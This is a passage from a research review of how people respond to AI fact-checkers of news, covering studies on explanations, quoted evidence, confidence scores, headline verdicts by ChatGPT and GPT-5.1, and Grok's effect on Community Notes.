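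With 16 people per group, the experiment could detect only large differences. Current models would also get far fewer of these claims wrong, but their remaining errors aren't necessarily easier to spot, and may be harder to spot if their explanations are more fluent.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off with a newer model. They asked 162 people to check details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science news articles, such as where a study took place. On average, 30% of the details were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw a generated explanation.

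| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Share of all details accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong details accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Right details rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The last two rows are estimates from the published averages. The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but people with explanations accepted about three times as many wrong details as people with paragraphs. They also trusted the AI system more, but rated the explanations no more trustworthy than other groups rated the paragraphs or the full article.

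The experiment's instructions probably increased over-reliance on the explanations. They told the model to justify each detail, including the wrong ones, though it sometimes explained why a detail was wrong instead. They also told participants that a different AI would check the answer. Aletheia has a similar fault because GPT-4 writes its explanation without seeing the evidence, so it can do little except justify the verdict.

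The type of support mattered most for complex details, such as a study's main finding, and made no clear difference to accuracy for simple ones, such as a location. A news checker may therefore need to show more evidence for a claim about a report's conclusion than for one about a date.

Links to sources can offset some of the overreliance that explanations cause. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional AI assistant. They varied whether the answer was right and whether it came with an explanation, clickable sources or both. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted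 itself.

Longer explanations don't seem to help users catch errors. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations made participants more confident in AI answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Separating the verdict from its evidence

An explanation usually combines a verdict, reasons and evidence, so these experiments can't show which part causes over-reliance. Jain and colleagues tested the parts separately in ten experiments, one without assistance and nine with different displays. Each had about 72 participants, who judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. The AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence score. The main results cover 280 sentences for which its confidence score was 62%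 or lower and its verdicts were right only 60.5% of the time.

The most useful display showed search results and selected quotations, but no verdict. When the assistant's hidden verdict was right, people with this display were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the hidden verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Search results without the quotations made no clear difference in either case, so selecting the quotations seems to have been the most useful thing the assistant did.

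Adding the reasoning and the verdict raised people's accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but when it was wrong, they were significantly less accurate than without help. Showing a verdict with only a confidence score also led people to rely on it too much. A verdict alone did not cause a statistically significant drop in accuracy, but this does not show that it is harmless.

The harm from the confidence score is surprising, because the assistant was fairly well calibrated. It showed its confidence in words and percentages, such as "low (65%)", as a warning on all 280 sentences, but participants may have taken the percentage as a sign of careful calculation. *On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment* also reports that wrong labels from a language model misled crowd workers, although the workers were less confident when they made these mistakes.

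These results apply only to doubtful cases. When the assistant was more confident about a sentence, it was usually more accurate than people, so hiding its verdict could have led them to make more mistakes.

The advantage of showing only evidence also disappeared in a later round, when participants from the same pool had more practice and were better at the task. Showing them everything, including the verdict and confidence score, made them less accurate than giving them no help. Most users of a news checker will have much less practice than these participants.

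### When the evidence is one click away

An on-request tool has to give an answer, so a developer will usually want to show evidence alongside the verdict. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of display with 208 people and eight claims, most of them from fact-checking websites. Everyone saw a small language model's verdict and its certainty as a percentage. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a control group saw only a sentence repeating the verdict and percentage. All three groups could open two evidence documents in the same window. Half of the verdicts were wrong, and people chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research.

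| | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of uncertainty | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a right verdict | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used a wrong verdict | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

Across all groups, people relied on right verdicts 73.4% of the time and wrong ones 35.7% of the time. Reliance did not differ significantly between the groups. Explanations replaced some reading, since people who had one were less likely to open both documents for every claim. Even so, participants said they used the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other information.

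The certainty percentage also influenced participants, who used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones. Warren and colleagues had chosen claims for which high-certainty verdicts were wrong as often as low-certainty ones, so the percentage didn't indicate accuracy. Participants couldn't know this, and users of a badly calibrated checker wouldn't know it either.

The researchers removed source names so that opinions of particular publishers would not affect the results. Participants disliked this and tried to guess how reliable a document was from its language and format. Some treated statistics as a sign of a respectable source, although anyone can put numbers in a false article. A checker should therefore show the publisher's name next to each quotation.

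### Why the studies disagree about explanations

Explanations increased over-reliance in three of these studies but not in the one by Warren and colleagues. The most important difference is probably what the control group saw. In Warren and colleagues' study, the control group also had a verdict to follow, so the result shows only that adding an explanation did no clear further harm. Si and colleagues instead compared people who saw explanations with people who got no help and people who saw passages without a verdict.

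Access to evidence may also have limited the harm. People who saw only explanations in the experiments by Si and colleagues and Irons and colleagues had no evidence to check them against. But Si and colleagues also tested explanations together with passages, which came to almost 1,900 words per claim, and people still did badly when the explanation was wrong. Checking an explanation against two documents is easier, especially when the explanation points to the relevant lines, as it did in the study by Warren and colleagues.

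People also open evidence more often when it appears in the same window. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the evidence was linked on outside websites, and participants clicked on at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time. In a later experiment, where the documents opened in the same window, 64% of participants read both documents for every claim, and only three of the 208 never opened any. Warren and colleagues suspect that the links in the earlier experiment helped partly because the sources looked credible. Kim and colleagues had checked those sources beforehand, which no live checker can do for every page it cites.

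The answers people can choose from also affect the results. Si and colleagues made people say "true" or "false", so anyone who doubted an explanation still had to guess. A "do more research" option lets a doubtful person easily avoid a wrong verdict without finding the right answer. In pilot sessions with true-or-false answers, Warren and colleagues noticed that people read the evidence and largely ignored the AI, so they changed the question. The new question measures reliance on the AI well, but it doesn't show how often people reached the right answer.

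Users can open the evidence and still make a poor decision. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with chatbots, 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but over-reliance persisted. Some asked the chatbot to check its own answer. A button labelled "check this verdict" would encourage the same mistake if it only sent the claim back to the model that produced the verdict.

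### How users react to a wrong verdict

In most of these experiments, people could not choose what kind of help they got, but *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (Thinh, Du and colleagues, 2026) let them. FYI is a browser extension for articles based on published data. Its automatic check gives a verdict with a chart and step-by-step reasoning. Users can also ask an AI chat, search the data in a table or draw their own charts. The researchers planted six claims in an article about the film industry and watched 22 people use FYI on it.

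One participant relied on the automatic check at first, saw it give a wrong verdict, and did not use it again in that session. Others lost confidence when the automatic check and the chat gave different numbers for the same correlation, although both pointed in the same direction. Ten participants treated agreement between tools as a reason to stop checking, even though FYI's two AI tools run on the same model.

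Abandoning a tool after one error is an overreaction if the tool is usually right. The researchers compared 79 verdicts on the planted claims with their own.

| Researchers' verdict | Number | Automatic check agreed | Participants agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 45 | 98% | 93% |
| Misleading | 29 | 41% | 52% |
| Impossible to verify from the data | 5 | 0% | 60% |
| **All** | **79** | **71%** | **76%** |

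The automatic check did very well on sound claims but missed most of the misleading ones. Most of the errors came from one claim, which combined a correct statement that dramas had the highest average rating with the conclusion that audiences universally prefer serious storytelling. Checking the data can confirm the rating, but a reader has to notice that the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Participants did only slightly better, and their average confidence across all their verdicts was 6.35 out of 7.

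The 79 verdicts come from only six claims, and the participants were university-educated people who used AI almost daily. They also knew researchers were watching them check claims, which probably made them more careful. After an automatic check, they drew their own chart in 55 cases. Few ordinary readers would do that, and one participant who found charts too demanding avoided them. Participants who knew less about data were more willing to leave the decision to the AI.

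Still, FYI shows why a single error can do lasting damage when users can't tell what caused it. Users who see only "true" and later learn that the verdict was wrong have no reason to expect the checker to do better next time. If the *Courier* story gets a wrong verdict because the server could not open the laboratory report, the display should show that reason. The user can then open the report and keep using the checker for other articles.

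### Choosing what to show

The table compares the main options, based on these experiments. Only some of the experiments were about news, and none tested all the options together, so the ranking is a judgement.

| Display | Speed and effort | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Very quick to read, but users misread the scale | Can influence users even when it doesn't predict errors |
| Label | Very quick to read | Depends almost entirely on whether the checker is right |
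| Explanation | Quick, with little effort | Largest gain when right, largest loss when wrong |
| Quoted evidence | Slower than an explanation, faster than the full source | Moderate gain when right, little or no loss when wrong |
| Cautious wording | Adds a few words | Can reduce over-reliance, but may also weaken right verdicts |

Cautious wording is the easiest safeguard to add. *U-Lens* (2026) reviews research in which hedges and statements of confidence changed how much people trusted, agreed with and relied on a model's answers. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced over-reliance. Veracity similarly avoids the phrase "completely false". But if every verdict carries the same hedge, users can't tell which ones deserve more doubt. The wording should be more cautious when the checker is less likely to be right, and should give the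 reason, such as "only one source" or "the sources disagree".

For most claims, the best compromise seems to be a short label above one or two lines quoted from the strongest evidence. Users can read two lines in a few seconds, and they are more likely to look at evidence in the same window than to follow a link. The publisher's name, the date and a link should appear beside each quotation, with any longer explanation behind a button. For the *Courier*'s claim, the label might read "Contradicted by the laboratory's report", followed by the line of the report that names the only affected school. A user can compare that line with the headline without knowing how the checker works.

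Quotations can also mislead, because a model may quote a line that supports its verdict and leave out a following sentence that changes the line's meaning. The program should copy quotations word for word from the page and link to the passage where each one appears. When sources conflict, the display should quote both sides even if the label favours one.

A checker could also change its display according to how likely it is to be right. Si and colleagues suggest showing an explanation when it is probably correct and the retrieved passages when it is probably wrong. Jain and colleagues tested a related rule, accepting the assistant's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and otherwise using the majority vote of several people who had seen the evidence. This was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the assistant alone. A single reader would do less well than a group, but a news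 checker could use the same rule to choose between showing a label and showing only quotations under the heading "We couldn't settle this". The rule works only if the confidence score is well calibrated on the kind of stories users submit.

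## What verdicts do to belief, sharing and reading

Whether people say they trust a checker is a poor guide to what they will do with its verdicts, though asking them is the easiest way to find out whether it influences them.

### What people say about AI fact-checks

Sallami and Aïmeur surveyed 250 people about Aletheia. Some came from the researchers' own group and the rest from two websites that supply survey participants. Most (88%) were under 35. Participants watched a video explaining how the extension works, then rated statements about it from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They gave an average rating of 3.96 to the statement that they would trust the claim checker to help them make informed decisions about news.

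That figure measures trust, not reliance, because the study didn't test whether anyone would follow a wrong verdict. The ratings also barely varied, averaging 4.00 for the claim checker, 3.98 for a discussion forum and 3.99 for a feed of recent fact-checks. Participants agreed (3.99) that the feed encouraged them to check facts more often, although the study describes no period of everyday use in which their habits could have changed. The scores probably reflect general goodwill towards a tool that sounds useful.

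Verasight's *Trust in AI to fight online misinformation remains low* reports a November 2025 survey of 1,000 American adults, in which two thirds had little or no trust in AI to identify misinformation and prevent its spread, and 28% had some or a great deal. The question covered both automatic filtering by platforms and checks that a reader requests, and someone who dislikes the filtering may still ask a chatbot about a headline.

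Many people could use help judging what they read, since only 37% of Americans find it easy to know whether information is true, according to a 2026 AP-NORC poll. The Reuters Institute's 2026 survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets found that weekly use of chatbots for news had risen from 7% to 10%, the University of Oxford reports. According to The Decoder, about a third of people who get news from chatbots use them to check how reliable a source is, and this use ranks especially high in countries where trust in news is low. A third of that 10% would be only about 3% of everyone surveyed.

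People can also respond to a check from a source they distrust. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) describes an experiment led by Cameron Martel with more than 14,000 Americans. Warning labels from fact-checkers reduced belief in false headlines by nearly 28% and willingness to share them by roughly 25%. Among people with low trust in fact-checkers, the labels still reduced sharing by more than 16%. Those labels came from humans and appeared without users requesting them, but a developer should expect a similar gap between what users say about an AI checker and what they do with its verdicts.

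### ChatGPT's checks on forty headlines

DeVerna and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to testing an on-request checker, because some participants could decide for each headline whether to see a check. They recruited 2,159 Americans and showed everyone the same 40 political headlines. Half of the headlines were true, and equal numbers favoured Democrats and Republicans. The researchers asked one group whether they believed each headline and another whether they would share it, because thinking about accuracy can change what people share.

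In each set, a control group saw only the headlines. A second group always saw a check by ChatGPT 3.5, and a third could open the same check by clicking a button. A fourth group saw checks written by a person.

The main measure was discernment, the share of true headlines a person believes (or would share) minus the share of false ones. Someone who believes 12 of the 20 true headlines and 6 of the 20 false ones has a discernment of 60% − 30%, or 30 points. If a checker makes that person more skeptical of all headlines, so that they believe 8 true ones and 2 false ones, their discernment is still 30 points (40% − 10%). Researchers who measured only belief in false headlines would count this as a success.

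ChatGPT had no web search. The researchers gave it each headline and asked whether it was likely to be true.

| | Called true | Called false | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 18 | 2 |

It was therefore right about 90% of the false headlines but only 15% of the true ones. The next table shows how each kind of check changed discernment, in percentage points, compared with the control group.

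| | Belief | Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's check, always visible | −4.5 | −0.4 |
| ChatGPT's check, behind a button | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| Check written by a person | +18.1 | +9.0 |

Both changes for the human checks were statistically significant, but none of the changes for ChatGPT was. ChatGPT's average combines effects that varied with its answers. When it wrongly called a true headline false, belief in that headline fell by 12.75 points. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by 9.12 points. These answers affected 4 of the 20 true headlines and 2 of the 20 false ones, so they lowered average discernment by about 12.75 × 4/20 + 9.12 × 2/20, or 3.5 points, which is most of the 4.5-point drop.

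People became 11.09 points more willing to share true headlines that ChatGPT had confirmed, but also 9.77 points more willing to share false ones on which its verdict was uncertain.

The gap between ChatGPT and the human checks doesn't show that people prefer human checkers, because the checks also differed in other ways. The human checks were always right, opened with a clear verdict and described the publisher as trustworthy or unreliable. DeVerna and colleagues also told the ChatGPT groups where the checks came from, but told the human-check group only that it would see fact-checking information. They added the human-check group a year later, at reviewers' request.

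The human checks helped mainly by raising belief in true headlines, by 15.6 points. Belief in false headlines hardly changed. ChatGPT confirmed only three true headlines, so it had little chance to produce the same benefit.

### Why people who opened checks believed more false headlines

In the belief group with the button, participants opened an average of 21.6 checks out of 40, but few people were close to that average. About half of the participants in the button groups opened nearly all the checks, 36.7 on average, and the rest opened an average of 7.5. Participants in this survey opened checks on true and false headlines about equally often.

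People who opened the check on a false headline were more likely to believe the headline, even when ChatGPT had correctly called it false. In that case, belief was 29 points higher among people who had opened the check than among people who had not. For true headlines, belief among people who had opened the check was 7 points higher when ChatGPT confirmed the headline, not significantly different when it was unsure, and 17 points lower when it wrongly called the headline false. The higher belief in false headlines among people who opened the check does not by itself show that the checks backfired.

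This comparison can't show how the checks affected belief, because participants chose which ones to open. Suppose 100 people who open every check already believe half of all false headlines, while 100 others who open none believe a fifth of them. Even if the verdicts change nobody's mind, belief will be 30 percentage points higher among the people who opened the checks. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that some participants already believed a headline and opened the check to confirm it, or to see whether the AI was wrong.

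Results from the group that always saw the checks support this explanation. People in that group read the same correct "false" verdicts, which did not significantly raise their belief in those headlines. If the verdicts themselves had caused a 29-point increase, this group should have shown a similar one.

The fair comparison is between everyone who had the button and everyone in the control group, because chance alone decided who was in each. It gives a difference in belief discernment of −0.27 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.52 to +5.03. If the button affects people only when they click it, dividing by the share of checks they opened gives the average effect of opening one:

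−0.27 / (21.6/40) = −0.5 points

The interval widens in the same way, to about −10 to +9 points. The experiment found no benefit from offering ChatGPT's checks on request, but the interval is too wide to rule out a moderate benefit or harm for people who used them.

A developer could learn more about people who request checks by randomising when they see the verdict. Half would see it before saying whether they believe the headline, and half would see it afterwards. Both groups would then consist of people who wanted a verdict.

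### How people respond to a newer model

ChatGPT 3.5 was uncertain or wrong about 17 of the 20 true headlines, but newer models with web search confirm most true ones. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) tested chatbots built on GPT-5.1 with 705 Americans. Each person rated eight political headlines from 1 (completely distrust) to 5 (completely trust), discussed them with a chatbot, and rated them again.

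The researchers made one chatbot left-leaning and one right-leaning by restricting the outlets each could search and instructing each to reflect that ideology. Depending on the chatbot and the study, 80% to 91% of verdicts on true headlines and 85% to 91% of verdicts on false ones were correct. Participants had to use both chatbots in study 1 but chose one in study 2. The table shows the average change in trust.

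| Headline and verdict | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True, called unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False, called unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline reduced trust about as much as a correct one increased it. People were less swayed when the chatbot called a false headline true, perhaps because they had other reasons to doubt the headline. Better models therefore help by making fewer mistakes, but users still tend to follow the remaining ones.

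The accuracy figures are probably too high for breaking news. All the false headlines and 38% of the true ones came from fact-checks, and the chatbots had instructions to cite fact-checking sites when possible. Participants also had to talk to a chatbot about every headline, and no comparison group rated the headlines twice without talking to a chatbot. Some participants may have changed their ratings because they thought the researchers expected it.

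### When users know which model is answering

Besides studying requests on X, Renault and colleagues ran a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of participants' beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. This is a much better result than ChatGPT 3.5 produced.

Telling participants that a check came from Grok made Republicans and Democrats respond differently, but naming Perplexity did not. The model's reputation therefore affected how people responded to its checks. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that warning people before a conversation that the model favoured the opposing party made it less persuasive.

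Politics had less effect in the experiments by He, Horne and Nevo. When participants could choose a chatbot, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives the right-leaning one. But when they had to use both, their trust usually followed the verdict, whichever chatbot gave it. The main exception was a true headline politically distant from the participant. For such headlines, confirmation from a chatbot they considered politically distant increased their trust less than confirmation from one they saw as closer to the middle.

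Grok's name may explain part of this difference. Many people already have an opinion about Grok and its owner, Elon Musk, but participants had no experience with the researchers' chatbots and had to infer the chatbots' politics from lists of outlets and the chatbots' answers.

People who distrust AI for political reasons still respond to some of its fact-checks. The LSE USAPP blog (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,450 Republicans used a simulated social media feed. The posts endorsed statements President Trump had actually made, most of which were false. The author concludes that AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement with such posts.

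Hiding the model's name to avoid a partisan reaction would be a mistake, because users need it to find out how accurate the tool is. Partisan reactions may be less of a problem for a private app than for Grok's public replies. People who distrust a model can avoid asking it, but they will still see its answers when somebody else tags it in a thread.

### Which readers gain from help

Individual readers can differ greatly from the average. In *Rating Reliability and Bias in News Articles*, Horne, Nevo and colleagues (2019) asked 654 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to rate political articles for reliability and bias on 10-point scales. One group saw only the text. A second also saw two classifiers' estimates of how likely the article was to be unreliable or biased. A third saw these estimates with an explanation of the features behind them, such as emotional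 tone and subjective language.

The assistant improved people's ratings when it explained its estimates, and people needed some explanation to find the estimates convincing across different types of news. People who often read and shared news on social media were worse at recognising unreliable and biased articles than people who did not. Frequent news readers and people familiar with politics did much better. These groups also differed in how far they followed the assistant, so testing a tool only on frequent news readers may mislead a developer.

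Horne and colleagues made the assistant's task easy by using only articles on which all five of their expert raters agreed, and the classifiers made no errors on them. On average, the classifiers gave the reliable articles an 86% probability of being reliable and the unreliable ones 17%. Following this advice could only help participants, so the experiment can't show which readers would have caught a mistake.

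A tool can also try to help readers get better at checking news themselves. In *I Started to Actually Develop Confidence*, Khatiwada, Syed and colleagues (2026) tested a browser dashboard that shows signs of bias, emotional language and source quality, and encourages readers to look at other sources. In a laboratory, 100 people, mostly aged 18 to 34, read news articles with or without the dashboard.

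People with the dashboard interacted more with the articles, made more web searches and cross-checked more sources. They were also better at identifying false information and felt more confident about judging credibility. However, greater confidence helps only if readers' judgements improve as much, and it could make them less likely to check the next article.

The searching is more encouraging than the confidence, because it means readers did more than accept the dashboard's ratings. But participants knew that researchers were studying how they read, which may have affected their behaviour. The dashboard also combined several features, so the study can't show which of them helped. Khatiwada and colleagues describe the results as indicative patterns, not definitive causal effects. The dashboard only simulated live analysis, and its benefits could disappear if a real version often mislabelled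 articles.

### Why the experiments disagree

The most important difference between the experiments is how often the checker was right. The trust changes measured by He, Horne and Nevo allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Suppose a checker is right about 90% of both true and false headlines and wrong about the rest. Using the figures from study 1,

change in trust in true headlines = 0.9 × 0.93 − 0.1 × 0.96 = +0.74

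change in trust in false headlines = −0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 0.45 = −0.66

The gap in trust between true and false headlines grows by 1.4 points on the five-point scale. If the checker instead gives the same mix of answers as ChatGPT 3.5, trust falls by 0.46 for true headlines and 0.75 for false ones, so the gap grows by only 0.3. With the figures from study 2, the gap grows by 1.6 points in the first case and 0.9 in the second.

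This calculation assumes that people would respond to each kind of answer the same way whatever the overall mix of answers, which may be wrong. It still predicts a small gain for ChatGPT 3.5, but DeVerna and colleagues found none. Accuracy therefore probably explains much of the disagreement, but not all of it.

The effect of uncertain answers is harder to predict. Uncertain answers from ChatGPT made people more likely to believe false headlines, but "unverifiable" verdicts from GPT-5.1 lowered trust in false headlines in both studies. The wording may explain the difference. ChatGPT often wrote that a claim was possible but that it had no information about it, and a reader could take "possible" as mild support. GPT-5.1 had to begin with the label "Unverifiable", which may sound more like a warning.

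Neither response is ideal, because a lack of evidence should leave the reader's belief about where it was. For the *Courier*'s story, "We found no independent report yet" is better than "It is possible that four schools have lead in their water". Developers should test the wording of unsure answers separately on true and false stories, since a phrase that makes people more cautious about false stories may also make them doubt true ones.

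The experiments also measured different outcomes. DeVerna and colleagues made people answer yes or no, so someone who moved from strong to mild doubt would still answer "no". A five-point scale records that change, but it also lets someone who has just read a verdict easily shift their rating slightly towards it, even though they might still share the story.

### Source ratings during three weeks of browsing

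Survey participants give their full attention to a few headlines, which ordinary readers rarely do. Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022), in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, tested NewsGuard's extension during ordinary browsing. The extension is not an on-request checker, since it shows ratings automatically next to search results and social media posts, but the study is relevant because few other experiments have recorded what people read after installing a credibility tool.

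In May and June 2020, the researchers randomly chose some participants in an American panel and paid them to install the extension. Of the 3,337 people who completed both surveys, 968 also let the researchers record which websites they visited.

After three to four weeks, the extension had no measurable average effect on how much reliable or unreliable news people read. It also had no measurable effect on trust in the media or on belief in ten widely shared claims about COVID-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement. The study was large enough to detect fairly small effects, about 0.09 standard deviations for browsing and 0.065 for attitudes.

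People ignored the ratings even though few of them disliked the extension. Among those who installed it, 94% felt neutral or positive about it and 41% liked it, so a satisfaction survey would have made the tool look successful.

The effect was small partly because most participants had little to improve. More than 65% had not visited a single unreliable news site in the weeks before the experiment, and the sites they read had an average NewsGuard score of 87.6. They may also have seen few ratings before choosing what to read, since the median participant spent only a few seconds a day on Google's results pages.

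The results were different for the tenth of participants whose news had the lowest average scores. Their average rose by 5.4% while the extension was working and by 8.6% in the first two weeks of July, after the free version stopped showing ratings. For someone whose news sources average 65 points, these increases would be about 3.5 and 5.6 points. Since the larger increase came after the ratings disappeared, readers may have learned which sites to avoid.

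This evidence is promising but weak. A tenth of 968 is about 97 people, only some of whom were offered the extension. Aslett and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, and they looked for effects in several groups, which makes a chance finding more likely. They found no significant improvement in reading among older people, Republicans or people with weak digital skills. In Nieman Lab's *Do browser extensions keep anyone away from fake news sites?* (2022), Guess called even this lasting effect rare for such a subtle intervention and said the team hoped to study heavy readers of misinformation for longer.

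Readers who trust an unreliable site have little reason to ask an on-request checker about its articles. The checker might do more for readers who already doubt a story, since it gives them a specific answer when they want one. The NewsGuard experiment can't show whether it does.

### Two weeks with a tool that readers control

*A Browser Extension for in-place Signaling and Assessment of Misinformation* reports a two-week study of 32 people who used an extension called Trustnet. When a user opens a page, a side panel shows how people the user has chosen to trust assessed it. Links to pages those people consider inaccurate appear faded with a red cross.

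The researchers asked each participant to assess two items a day, so the amount of activity doesn't show how often people would use the tool voluntarily. The study also had no control group, and its main purpose was to learn what people wanted from such a tool. On some subjects, participants wanted more than a professional fact-checker's opinion. For foreign affairs, for example, they mentioned immigrants and journalists from other countries.

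Assessing an article may affect a reader before any verdict appears. The researchers cite earlier work in which people who had to judge a story's accuracy became less likely to share false ones. Asking a checker about a story could have a similar effect, because the reader has stopped to wonder whether it is true. To separate this effect from the verdict's, an experiment would need a group that clicks the checker and is asked to think about accuracy, but receives no verdict.

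The effect of such reminders seems to be small on real platforms. Glauser describes advertisements that encouraged social media users to think about accuracy. In a study of 33 million Facebook users, they reduced the sharing of misinformation by 2.6% among people who had shared it before. On Twitter, the reduction was up to 6.3%. These reductions are much smaller than the 25% drop in Martel's survey experiment, though an advertisement is also a weaker intervention than a warning label on the story itself. Developers can't assume that an effect on what people say they would share will be as large in practice.

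### Community Notes after Grok's arrival

A checker can also affect people who never use it. If X users ask Grok instead of writing Community Notes, they may leave fewer human corrections for both Grok and readers to rely on.

Community Notes activity fell after X let users summon Grok in replies in March 2025. In a working paper described by Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used the three months before the launch to estimate what would have happened without Grok. In the three months after it, users requested, wrote and rated significantly fewer notes than estimated, and fewer people contributed. Renault and colleagues also observed a substantial fall in proposed notes. They suspect users treat AI checks as a substitute for notes, but say their data do not establish the cause.

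A three-month trend can easily be wrong about Grok's effect, because it includes the effects of everything else that changed at the time. For example, contributors may have been getting tired. An October 2025 Indicator article reports signs of fatigue among them, found in a study by its writer and two colleagues, and says that X never publishes about 90% of notes. Volunteers might well lose interest when hardly anyone sees their work.

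The programme also depends on a small number of very active people. By late 2024, about 40,000 people were writing at least one note a month, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025). Since the start of that year, the top 1% of authors had written 36% of the notes that raters found helpful. If a few hundred of these authors stopped, the number of helpful notes could fall sharply.

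The number of published notes no longer shows how active volunteers are, because X began accepting notes from AI programs in September 2025. Indicator reports that the AI programs' share of helpful notes rose from 11% in December to about 18% in early January. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) cites a later report that eight AI bots write half of all notes, although human contributors still rate the notes and decide which ones X displays. Researchers testing whether Grok discouraged volunteers therefore have to count human authors separately.

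Grok also answers many questions that Community Notes would not have covered. Wack and Warren found that 84.4% of the posts users asked Grok about had received no note, not even an unpublished one. Contributors had written 2,981 notes saying that a queried post was accurate, but X's rules prevent it from displaying them. Readers who want confirmation that a post is true can therefore get it from Grok but not from a displayed note.

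### What nobody has measured over months

No published study seems to have followed users of an on-request news checker for several months while recording what they believed, shared and read. The experiments with ChatGPT and GPT-5.1 measured responses within a single session. The NewsGuard experiment recorded browsing for longer, but its ratings appeared automatically.

Several important effects could appear only with longer use. People might stop asking once the tool is no longer new; most Grok users in one sample asked only once. They might become more careful after seeing the checker make a mistake, or rely on it more because they rarely notice one. They might learn to look for original documents, the outcome hoped for in the dashboard study, or stop looking because the checker does it for them. It is also unclear how long a corrected belief lasts when the reader keeps seeing the false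 story elsewhere.

Researchers could measure these effects by randomly giving some people the checker and following everyone for six months. They would record requests, verdicts and, with permission, browsing and sharing. Surveys at one, three and six months would ask both groups about the same recent stories, including true ones. The researchers would also need to check the tool's verdicts to see what people did after a wrong one. They could then switch the tool off and keep measuring for a few weeks, as the NewsGuard experiment did.

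The trial would have to be large because many people with the tool would rarely use it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

If the tool improves discernment by 0.1 standard deviations among people who use it, and everyone given the tool uses it, the trial needs about 1,570 people per group. If only half use it, the average effect drops to 0.05 and the trial needs about 6,270 per group. Comparing people who used the tool with those who did not would avoid the need for a larger trial, but would have the same problem as the opened checks in the ChatGPT experiment.
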